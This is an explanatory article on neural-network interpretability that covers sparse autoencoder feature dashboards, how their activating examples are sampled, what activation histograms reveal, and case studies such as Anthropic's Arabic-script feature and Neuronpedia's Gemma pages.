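# Feature Dashboards and Activating Examples as Explanations of Neural Network Features

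## What does a feature dashboard show, and where did the format come from?

A feature dashboard is a page that shows how one internal component of a neural network behaves. It mainly shows real inputs, usually snippets of text or images, that the component responds to. It also includes a histogram of how strongly the component responds, its response frequency, and a table of the output words it makes more or less likely. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use dashboards to form a first idea of what a component does. The format grew out of older practices in neuroscience and the study of image classifiers. It took its present form in October 2023, when the AI company Anthropic published a browser with a page for every component it had extracted from a small language model.

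### Units, directions and polysemanticity

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. A unit is one position in that list, as set by the network's design. It can be a single neuron or, in image networks, a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every place in the image. A unit's activation is the number it takes on a given input, and an activation at or near zero means that the unit is not responding. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each unit takes a new activation at each token, so a display can mark the exact tokens on which a unit responded.

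Some units in a neural network respond to only one kind of input, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

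The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more kinds of thing than it has units by giving each kind its own direction. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and the activation along it is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its weight. A layer can have many more usable directions than units if the directions overlap somewhat, and the overlap does little harm as long as few of the things represented are present at the same time.

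The same work describes a feature that a neuron-by-neuron display would miss. Bricken and colleagues found a direction in their model that responds mainly to Arabic script. The direction is spread across many neurons, with 27 of the layer's 512 having a coefficient of at least 0.1 in magnitude. When the team searched every neuron's twenty strongest examples for Arabic, they found it for only one neuron, which had one Arabic example, one Cyrillic and eighteen English. Someone with only a page for each neuron would have had no reason to suspect that the model treated Arabic script separately.

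Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic units. Bricken and colleagues also tried to train networks without superposition, by forcing very few units to be active at a time, and the units still came out polysemantic. They explain this using a network with one unit, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next token. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. If the unit fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and splits its probability evenly over three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the unit fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the unit that responds to two unrelated kinds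 of input.

### The sparse autoencoder and its features

If units are the wrong thing to look at, one can search for better directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as follows. Let $x$ be the list of a layer's activations at one token. For each entry $i$ in a dictionary of $F$ entries, the encoder computes

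$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The maximum replaces any negative number with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Each entry thus has its own row of weights $w_i$ and its own bias $c_i$, and it switches on only where the weighted sum plus the bias comes out above zero. The decoder holds a constant list $a$ and, for each entry, a column of weights $d_i$. It rebuilds the original activations from the entries that are on:

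$$\hat{x} = a + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + \dots + f_F |d_F|\big)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero at any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The second term includes the length of the decoder column, $|d_i|$, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening the column to match.

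$F$ is normally much larger than the number of units, so the encoder has to recover a long list of numbers from a short one. This is impossible in general but becomes feasible when almost all the entries of the long list are zero, which is why the sparsity penalty matters so much.

A feature here is one entry of the dictionary, together with the inputs that activate it and the direction it writes (its decoder column). Some papers call this a "latent." The word "feature" also has an older, looser sense, a concept that the network itself represents, and the two are easy to confuse. Researchers fit the dictionary from outside the network, so whether an entry corresponds to anything the network works with is an open question for each feature. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the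 fact.

The dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features and concentrated on a run with 4,096. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% of the variance does not appear on any feature's page. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so there is nothing to display for them.

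### One page, panel by panel

Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts dashboards for many models. A fairly typical example is feature 1566 in one of its SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google DeepMind. This SAE breaks down the residual stream at layer 20 (the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results) into 16,384 features.

The largest panel on a feature dashboard shows activating examples, which are real passages from a corpus on which the feature is active. The color behind each token shows how strongly the feature activates on it. Templeton and colleagues use white for no activation and orange for the strongest. For feature 1566, the examples came from a set of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, and a sampling scheme determines which ones appear on the dashboard.

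The activation histogram counts how many tokens fall at each level of activation, usually with the zeros left out.

The activation density beside it is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all. For feature 1566 it is 0.053%, or about one token in 1,900. If the share is the same in the pool of passages, the feature was active on about 2,500 tokens there, and a reader sees a few dozen of them at most.

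Two lists of logit weights show the ten tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises most and the ten whose logits it lowers most. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. For feature 1566, the raised tokens include "rod", " retriever" and the Arabic word for gate, all of which could follow "golden". Others, such as "Datuak" at the top of the list, have no evident link to "golden".

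A panel of similar features lists the features in the same dictionary whose directions are closest to this one's, measured by cosine similarity. Some pages also have panels that compare the feature with the model's neurons. On Neuronpedia's page for a feature of another Gemma model, the best-aligned neuron accounts for 0.5% of the direction's total weight, so the feature is far from matching any single neuron.

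The last panel is a box where readers can type any text and see where the feature activates. It is the only panel that lets them test a guess about the feature. In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Lin and Bloom (2024) explain that the site offers live testing because the strongest examples can mislead, and they call it crucial for checking whether a researcher has understood a feature.

Written labels appear at the top of the page. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to its site, language models generate these labels after seeing the feature's top activations.

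### From single cells to fifty million features

The practice of describing a cell by what excites it comes from neuroscience. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing them patterns of light, and described each cell by the pattern that made it fire, such as a bar at a particular angle. Researchers who studied image networks could do the same with far less effort, since a computer can run a whole collection of images through a network and sort them by how strongly they activate any unit. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published grids of the nine image patches that most strongly activated selected channels of a classifier. Others used synthetic images, which a computer optimises to activate a unit strongly.

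At first, such pictures appeared a few at a time in papers. In 2020, OpenAI's *Microscope* put a linkable page online for every neuron in several commonly studied vision networks. One reason was to make claims checkable. If a researcher claimed that a unit of InceptionV1 detects cars by drawing on one unit for wheels and another for windows, a colleague could open all three pages in seconds. Another reason was that systematically visualising a network can take hundreds of hours on specialised processors. For language models, the researcher Neel Nanda built Neuroscope, which has a page for each neuron showing the twenty passages that activate it most.

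Anthropic's browser applied the idea to SAE features instead of neurons. It covered all the features in 90 dictionaries and, unlike any earlier page of strongest images, combined activating examples with the effects on the output. It also showed the results of ablations, in which researchers remove a feature's contribution, run the rest of the model and record how the prediction of each token changes. A blue underline marked tokens that the feature had helped to predict, and a red one marked tokens whose prediction it had made worse. A second view listed every feature active on each token of a text.

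Anthropic's pages described its own models, and outside researchers wanted similar pages for theirs. *SAE-VIS* (McDougall, 2024) is an open-source library for creating dashboards like Anthropic's, with one view centred on a feature and another centred on a prompt. *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024) adapts that library to produce pages in bulk and can export them to Neuronpedia.

Neuronpedia began with written explanations of neurons. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, says he started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It used data from OpenAI, which had just used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. For a while the site was a role-playing game in which players wrote their own explanations. They submitted over 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin closed the game and turned the site into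 a host for SAE dashboards, with more than 600,000 of them at the relaunch.

By March 2025 Lin counted over 60 million features and similar objects from 11 models, with more than 3 billion recorded activations. In 2026 Neuronpedia offers over five terabytes of data and a search across 50 million entries, and covers recent models such as Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million neurons in ten models. Reading all 50 million searchable entries for ten seconds each would take almost sixteen years nonstop, so presumably no human has read most of these pages.

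The format has changed over time. Neuronpedia shows the strongest positive and negative examples side by side for a model that OpenAI trained with mostly zero weights, where negative activations also carry meaning. A page such as Apollo Research's *dashboard feature 447* lists, token by token, the activation and the output tokens that the feature pushed up or down at that point.

The kind of object displayed has changed over this history, and that matters more than the changes in layout. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells that already existed, and a channel in an image network is part of the network's architecture. An SAE feature, however, is produced by a fitting procedure, and changing the dictionary size or $\lambda$ gives different features. A reader of a modern dashboard therefore faces two questions, what the feature responds to and whether the network uses it at all.

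### What the reader has to supply

When Google DeepMind (2024) released its SAEs for Gemma 2, it gave the example of a feature that is active on one word in each of several phrases. The word is "nail" in a phrase about hitting a nail on the head, for instance, and "socks" in one about knocking people's socks off. The highlighted words have nothing in common, but the phrases around them are all idioms. A reader sees this at once, but has to infer it from the examples.

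The display is a non-verbal explanation because it shows activating examples without stating a rule for when the feature responds. A written label gives a rule, which others can test by collecting texts that fit it and checking whether the feature responds. Each example in the display is correct by construction, because the feature was active on that passage. Any errors arise when readers generalise from the examples, and two readers can infer different rules from the same page and never find out.

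Feature 1566, for example, has labels written by four language models. One label describes references to the Golden Gate in San Francisco, and the other three describe the word "Golden" in the names of awards, sports teams or other entities. The labels overlap but give different predictions for a text on the Golden Globes, which a reader could check in the live test box. The comparison is loose because the labels come from two prompting methods as well as four models. The methods do, however, work from the kind of material shown on the dashboard. Neuronpedia specifies that in another of its methods, *np_max-act-logits*, the model sees 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten highest logit weights.

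### Coherent, and in use

People usually present a dashboard as evidence for one of two claims. The first is that the feature is coherent, meaning that the inputs that activate it have something in common that a person can understand. The second is that the network uses the feature, so that removing or strengthening it would change the model's output in a fitting way. Templeton and colleagues call these specificity and influence on behaviour, and test each separately.

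Activating examples are evidence for the first claim only. An SAE is trained on activations, not on what the network does with them afterwards, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, its features could in principle reflect structure in the training text that has no bearing on the network's function. A reader raised the same worry in a comment on Lin and Bloom's announcement. The person who replied acknowledged that it was unclear what observation would distinguish the two cases, because capturing the structure of its data may well be useful to a model too.

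Bricken and colleagues gathered evidence of both kinds for the Arabic feature. To measure coherence, they found that Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. To test whether the model uses the feature, they removed it while the model processed an Arabic passage. The model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse, while its prediction of a full stop improved. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from one to ten, and the continuations shifted as expected for an Arabic feature. They chose this feature partly because a script is easy to define by its characters, and they say that such features are cherry-picked.

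Most dashboards offer less. The Neuronpedia page for feature 1566 has no ablation panel, and its only evidence of how the model uses the feature is the table of logit weights, which are calculated from the feature's direction without running the model on any text.

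## How are the displayed examples chosen?

A feature can be active on thousands of tokens, but its page has room for only a few dozen, so a program chooses which ones to show. The usual pipeline runs a corpus through the model and records the feature's activation at every token. It then cuts out a window of text around each token where the feature is active, drops repeated passages, selects some of the remaining windows and highlights the active tokens. Each step has settings, and changing them can change the page.

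### From a corpus to a pool of firings

Bricken and colleagues searched 100 million tokens of their model's training text, taking ten tokens from each of ten million passages. Neuronpedia's page for a feature of Gemma-2B-IT, another small Google model, draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. The difference in size matters for rare features. Bricken and colleagues report that their features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. A feature at the rare end would fire about 100 times in the larger sample but only about three times in the smaller one, which is too few to select from.

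The examples also depend on which text is searched. The Gemma-2B-IT page uses FineWeb, a collection of web pages, although the SAE was trained on OpenWebText. Neuronpedia's page for a Llama 3.1 feature uses SlimPajama. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired in 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large web corpus. Only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training text. An empty page can therefore mean that the corpus lacked the right text, and a full page may look different with another corpus.

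Passage length has a similar effect, because a language model's activations at a token depend on everything earlier in the passage. The SAE for Gemma-2B-IT was trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, but its dashboards were made from passages of 128 tokens, so they can't show a feature responding to something 300 tokens back. When Paulo and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, the share of features that never fired on RedPajama-v2 fell from 15% to 5%.

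The start of a passage needs special care because many models place a marker before the first word of every text, and activations on that marker can be abnormally large. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report 62 features from SAEs on a Llama model that fire almost only on the marker. The strongest examples of such a feature would be the openings of unrelated documents. Paulo and colleagues discarded the marker's activations for Gemma after learning that its SAEs had not been trained on them.

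The window around a firing limits how much of the cause a reader can see. Bricken and colleagues display four tokens on each side. Paulo and colleagues use 32 tokens with the firing anywhere among them, and Delisle and Tan use the firing and up to 32 tokens before it. Text after the firing cannot have caused it, since these models process text from left to right, but it can show what the feature helped to predict. In a narrow window, a feature that tracks the topic of a paragraph may look like a feature for the word it fired on. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the window's length within the range they tried made little difference to their interpretations, but they expect their set-up to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

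The same licence notice or cookie warning can appear in thousands of web documents, and identical text produces identical activations. Without a filter, a feature's twenty strongest examples could all be copies of one sentence. Taking ten tokens per passage limits how often one document can appear but does not catch copies in other documents. A filter can also remove too much. Bricken and colleagues call a feature "single token" if the most active token is the same in all 20 of its strongest examples, and a filter that allowed each token only once would make such a feature look more varied than it is.

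### Four selection schemes

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens in a corpus of 10 million, a density of 0.1%. Its activation is near 1 on 9,000 of those tokens, near 5 on 900 and near 20 on 100, with a maximum of 21. The dashboard has room for 20 examples.

The top examples are the 20 firings with the highest activations. They all come from the 100 firings with activations near 20 and make up 0.2% of all firings.

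Choosing firings at random gives each one the same chance of being displayed. On average, 18 of the 20 examples would be near 1, 1.8 near 5 and 0.2 near 20. About four in five such pages would have no example near 20.

To sample by equal bands of activation value, the program divides the range from zero to the maximum into bands of equal width and takes the same number of examples from each. With five bands, each is 4.2 wide. The firings near 1 fall in the lowest band, those near 5 in the second and those near 20 in the highest, while the other two bands are empty. A page of twelve then has four examples from each of the three groups, although there are 90 times as many firings near 1 as near 20.

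Quantile sampling sorts the firings by activation and divides them into bands with equal numbers of firings. Five bands would hold 2,000 firings each. The lowest four would contain only firings near 1, and the highest would contain 1,000 near 1, 900 near 5 and 100 near 20. Drawing four examples from each band gives, on average, 18 near 1, 1.8 near 5 and 0.2 near 20, the same as drawing 20 firings at random. The averages match because equal draws from equally large bands give every firing the same chance of selection. Quantile sampling only makes the mix of examples vary less from one sample to the next.

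| Scheme | Near 1 | Near 5 | Near 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 top examples | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 random firings | 18 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 from each of 5 equal bands of value | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 from each of 5 quantile bands | 18 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 top examples plus 5 from each quartile | 18 | 1.8 | 10.2 |

The last row is a mixture, with 30 examples instead of 20. It covers both ends of the range well but includes few examples from the middle.

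Top examples are also the easiest to collect, which may be one reason they are so common. A program can keep a running list of the 20 strongest activations and discard the rest, but it needs the feature's maximum before it can sort activations into bands that cover equal ranges of value.

### Who uses which

Anthropic's browser divides a feature's range of activation values into equal bands and shows examples from each. Bricken and colleagues chose this method because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing when a reader sees only the strongest examples. When they had Anthropic's model Claude label features, they gave it 49 examples per feature: ten from the highest band, two from each of twelve others, five random passages, and ten in which the feature's most activating tokens appear in other contexts. The last two groups can show where the feature stays inactive.

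Later work describes this scheme inaccurately. In a July 2024 post about its pipeline, EleutherAI says Bricken and colleagues drew their 49 examples from different quantiles, and Paulo and colleagues say their own quantile sampling follows the same approach. The two schemes show very different examples for a feature like the invented one. Equal bands of value give four firings near 20 among twelve examples, while quantile bands give an average of 0.2 among twenty.

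Neuronpedia describes the examples on its pages as top activations. Delisle and Tan use the mixture in the table's last row, with up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. They draw these examples from about 500,000 tokens.

After selecting the examples, the program highlights the active tokens, and the highlighting can alter the apparent pattern. EleutherAI's pipeline puts delimiters around active tokens and can leave tokens unmarked if their activation is below a chosen share of the passage's maximum. One sample passage that Paulo and colleagues use to instruct their model contains "till the cows come home", with activations of 5 on the first two words and 8 on the other three. A threshold of 70%, which EleutherAI used in one analysis, would leave only "cows come home" highlighted. The colour scale can also alter the apparent pattern. If it runs to the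 feature's overall maximum, the invented feature's firings near 1 are almost white, but if it runs to each passage's own maximum, they are as orange as the firings near 20.

### What the scheme does to the interpretation

EleutherAI compared several ways of choosing examples for features from GPT-2 and Llama-3 8B. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an interpretation of each feature from its strongest 10, 20 or 40 examples, a sample of the strongest 200, randomly chosen activating examples, or a half-and-half mixture. Interpretations based on the strongest examples were narrow and missed much of the feature's behaviour at lower activations, where those based on random examples did better.

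Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 500 features and gave figures. Their model saw 40 examples per feature. To score an interpretation, they had a language model use it to tell 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, from 100 that do not. They used three scores. Detection asks whether a whole passage activates the feature, and fuzzing asks whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the right ones. The embedding score uses a small model that turns text into lists of numbers, and measures whether activating passages are closer to the interpretation than other passages are. An interpretation that belongs to some other feature scores about 0.51 on all three. These are the medians:

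| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random firings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantile sampling | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Random and quantile sampling give almost the same scores, as the arithmetic for the invented feature suggests. Top examples score lower on fuzzing and detection but highest on embedding, possibly because a short phrase about one topic resembles the passages it describes more than a long list of conditions does. The differences between sampling methods are small compared with the spread between features. On fuzzing, the middle half of the features ran from 0.64 to 0.83 with top examples and from 0.69 to 0.87 with quantile sampling. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the score from 0.73 to 0.76, which is about as large as the differences between sampling methods.

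The breakdown by activation strength is more informative than the medians. Interpretations based on top examples were too narrow. They were better at rejecting passages that do not activate the feature but missed more of the passages that do, especially those that activate it weakly.

The schemes can differ much more on individual features. One feature's top examples led the model to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Examples from the whole distribution led to a description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". This broader description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one. For another feature, the top examples worked better. They led to a description of food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Random firings led to a vague description of words near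 prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, hardly better than chance. If a feature's weak firings are mostly noise, showing more of them hides the pattern.

The scoring method also favours broad sampling. It draws ten test passages from each tenth of the distribution, which gives an advantage to interpretations written from a similar mix, and EleutherAI says that matching the examples to the test passages should raise scores. Paulo and colleagues add that testing only on the strongest passages, as researchers often do, would have hidden the weakness of top examples. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues likewise say that evaluations by crowd workers typically cover only the highest-activating inputs and give unreliable results.

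A language model read the examples in these experiments. Paulo and colleagues also had a person write interpretations for 100 features, which scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about the same as the model's 0.76 and 0.74. The model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a human reader, though this comparison did not test whether the choice of scheme affects people in the same way.

Even with a fixed selection scheme, a feature's score can depend heavily on which examples are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) took about 250 features from each of two models and repeated the labelling and scoring with different random draws of activating examples. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if a feature keeps its score from draw to draw and near 0 if its score depends on the draw. On the smaller model,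 Pythia-160M, it was 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and −0.02 for simulation, which scores how well a language model predicts activations token by token from the interpretation. For both simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another no more than expected by chance.

Some of this instability may come from a shortage of examples. The team searched only 320,000 tokens, in 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens each, and requiring exactly ten activating examples per feature would have cut the usable features in the larger model by 51%. A bigger corpus might give steadier results, but many features are so rare that even several million tokens would contain too few examples.

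Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers report the corpus, its size and type of text, the number of examples, the rule for selecting them and the number of random draws. The configuration panel on Neuronpedia's Gemma-2B-IT page gives the corpus and the number and length of the passages, but no selection rule.

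## What can a reader learn from the activation histogram?

A dashboard shows a few dozen of a feature's firings, but its activation histogram covers every firing in the sample, so readers can use it to check how typical the displayed examples are. The histogram is easy to confuse with another plot that researchers use when they train sparse autoencoders.

An activation histogram counts tokens for one feature, while a density histogram counts the features in a whole dictionary, grouped by activation density on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The invented feature from the previous section, which fires on 10,000 of 10 million tokens, contributes 10,000 counts to its activation histogram but only one to the density histogram, at 10⁻³.

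### Rare, dense and dead features

The table shows how extreme features appear in each plot, for a sample of 4.7 million tokens like the one behind many Neuronpedia pages.

| Feature | Its own activation histogram | The dictionary's density histogram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never active ("dead") | Empty | Absent, because zero has no logarithm, unless the program assigns it a floor value |
| Active on one token in a million | About five firings, too few to give a shape | Far left, at 10⁻⁶ |
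| Active on 30% of tokens ("dense") | About 1.4 million firings in a smooth curve | Far right, just below 1 |

A feature can look dead just because the sample is small. A feature that fires on one token in ten million has about a 60% chance of never firing in 4.7 million tokens, assuming its firings are independent.

In the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, 168 of the 4,096 features never fired in 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups from most of their analysis. The density histogram of another of their dictionaries has two humps, one at about one token in 10 million and the other, which they call the "high density cluster", at about one in 100,000. By their informal count, almost all the features in the high density cluster are interpretable and almost none of the rarer ones are. They think the hump of rarer features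 is an artefact of training, and they found that longer training eliminates more of its features.

Neel Nanda found a similar cluster when he replicated the work on another one-layer model. More than half of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights. A single input activated 95% of them. The shared direction appeared again with other random seeds, which suggested to him that it reflects something in the model, but he could not interpret it. A hump at the far left of the density histogram therefore means that many of a dictionary's feature pages may show the same uninterpreted direction, or noise.

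### Counting firings and weighting them

Adding up the invented feature's activations gives 9,000 + 4,500 + 2,000 = 15,500.

| Firings | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 near 1 | 90% | 58% |
| 900 near 5 | 9% | 29% |
| 100 near 20 | 1% | 13% |

In a 200-pixel-high histogram of counts, the bar near 20 would be about two pixels tall, and a reader could easily miss it. If the program multiplies each bar's height by its activation, the same firings make up an eighth of the plot. Bricken and colleagues used a weighted plot like this, which they credit to earlier research on image networks.

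The argument for weighting the histogram by activation is that a feature adds its direction to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, so a firing at 20 adds twenty times as much as a firing at 1. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the feature's effect on next-token scores is also roughly proportional to its activation. They say the argument rests on heuristics for deeper models. The plot of counts is still the right one for a reader who wants to know what kinds of text activate the feature.

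Weighting does not make weak firings negligible. In the invented feature they still supply more than half of the total activation. Many units have activations that fall off roughly exponentially, and for these the calculation is simple. If the mean activation among firings is $m$, the share of firings above a level $t$ is $e^{-t/m}$, and the share of total activation that they carry is

$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{m}\right)e^{-t/m}$$

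The top 1% of firings start at $t \approx 4.6m$ and account for 5.6% of the total activation, and the strongest 19% account for half. The top examples on a page are therefore a small part of the feature's activity, whether measured by number of firings or by total activation.

### The Arabic-script test

A plain histogram shows how strongly a feature fires but not what it fires on. Bricken and colleagues added this information for their Arabic feature by colouring each bar according to whether the text was in Arabic script.

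To do this for millions of tokens, they needed a proxy, a score that a program can compute from the text alone. For a string of text $s$, the score is

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)}$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of the string in the training text as a whole. By Bayes' rule, $P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\,P(s) / P(\text{Arabic})$, so $P(s)$ cancels and the score becomes $\log\,[P(\text{Arabic} \mid s) / P(\text{Arabic})]$. The team set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string belongs to the Arabic blocks of Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any character does not. If $P(\text{Arabic})$ is about 0.0013, the score is about 6.6 for an Arabic string and about −16 for any other, so in practice the proxy is close to a yes-or-no test. Tokens that hold only a fragment of a character can fall in between,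 because the team scored them by how often the fragment occurs in Arabic text. Each token received the highest score of any string ending at it.

Arabic script accounts for 81% of the feature's firings, but the share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Even the weakest firings are on Arabic about 190 times as often as expected by chance. In the plot weighted by activation, most of the total comes from Arabic.

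Some of the apparent impurity comes from the proxy, which counts punctuation inside an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic because other scripts share it. Some may also come from the dictionary, since Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction at a slight angle to the ideal one will behave inconsistently at low activations. They also found a matching feature in a second model trained from a different random start, with activations that have a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The second feature is more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1, so weak impure firings are not inevitable in an Arabic-script feature.

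The coloured histogram is stronger evidence than a plain one because the proxy is based on Unicode rather than on the feature, so the test could have failed. It did fail for the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small part of its coloured histogram. Without the colour, a reader couldn't tell which of the two histograms belonged to an Arabic detector.

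The colours show the feature's specificity, which is the share of its firings that are on Arabic. Sensitivity is the share of Arabic tokens on which the feature fires. To check both together, the team measured a correlation of 0.74 between the feature and the proxy over 40 million tokens. They did the same for three other features, including one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

| Feature | What the proxy accepts | Correlation | Likely source of mismatch |
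| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA | Strings of A, T, C and G | 0.80 | The proxy rejects sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | Arabic Unicode blocks | 0.74 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew | Hebrew Unicode blocks | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first part of many characters |
| Base64 | Strings of the 64 permitted characters | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

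A correlation is hard to convert into a rate of missed tokens. Even a feature that fired on every Arabic token and no others, with exponentially distributed strengths, would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with a yes-or-no proxy. The individual misses are more informative. In a random sample, the Arabic feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature fired on all five. When the model's vocabulary splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the last, and another feature fires on the first.

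Few dashboards could include a plot like this, because most concepts have no simple computational test. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a feature for text about fantasy games.

### Humps, long tails and dense features

The number of humps in an activation histogram can be higher or lower than the number of meanings the feature has, though readers often take two humps to mean two meanings. The invented feature's three humps could be three unrelated topics or one topic at three strengths. A hump can also come from the processing. If a dashboard includes the marker at the start of each text, its abnormally large activations may form a separate hump at the far right. Many SAEs, including one for Gemma-2-2B on Neuronpedia, use JumpReLU, which sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and so leaves a gap in the histogram between zero and the threshold.

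A single hump can likewise hide several meanings. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, plotted the activations of units and SAE features separately for each class of text. One of their datasets sorts news stories into world, sports, business and science. For some units and features the four distributions overlapped completely, so that a pooled histogram would show one hump for four topics. For others they were clearly apart. The team measured the separation as

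$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution of activations on class $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. On the news stories, the average was 0.37 for Gemma-2-2B's own units, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The averages may flatter the SAEs somewhat, because the team gave a score of 1 to anything that fired on only one class, which is more likely for a rare feature. Either way, computing $D$ requires class labels, and a dashboard's histogram has none.

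A long right tail suggests that activation tracks a graded quantity, which can be the strength of evidence for a yes-or-no fact. Text is either in Arabic script or not, yet the Arabic feature's activations range from barely above zero to well above 5. Bricken and colleagues think activation often tracks something like intensity or confidence, and they note that the Arabic feature could fire more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic string. Their DNA feature may stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature. Exponential tails are common, so a reader can learn little about any one feature from the shape alone.

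A claim that a feature is graded needs a measurement that is independent of the feature's activation. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, used distance within a text to identify features that track position. They measured the activation along each feature's direction in 5,000 passages and computed its rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the passage. They classified a feature as tracking position if the correlation had an absolute value above 0.4.

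These position features are dense, meaning they are active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers have often dismissed dense features as uninterpretable, and there is evidence for this view. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, and reports a high-frequency band in which almost no feature is crisply interpretable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, warn that the usual average of interpretability scores over a dictionary can hide such features. Suppose 100 of 16,384 features are each active on 30% of tokens, and about 100 features are active on an average token. These 100 dense features make up 0.6% of the dictionary but about 30% of the features active on an average token. Smith and colleagues explored weighting each score by how often the feature fires.

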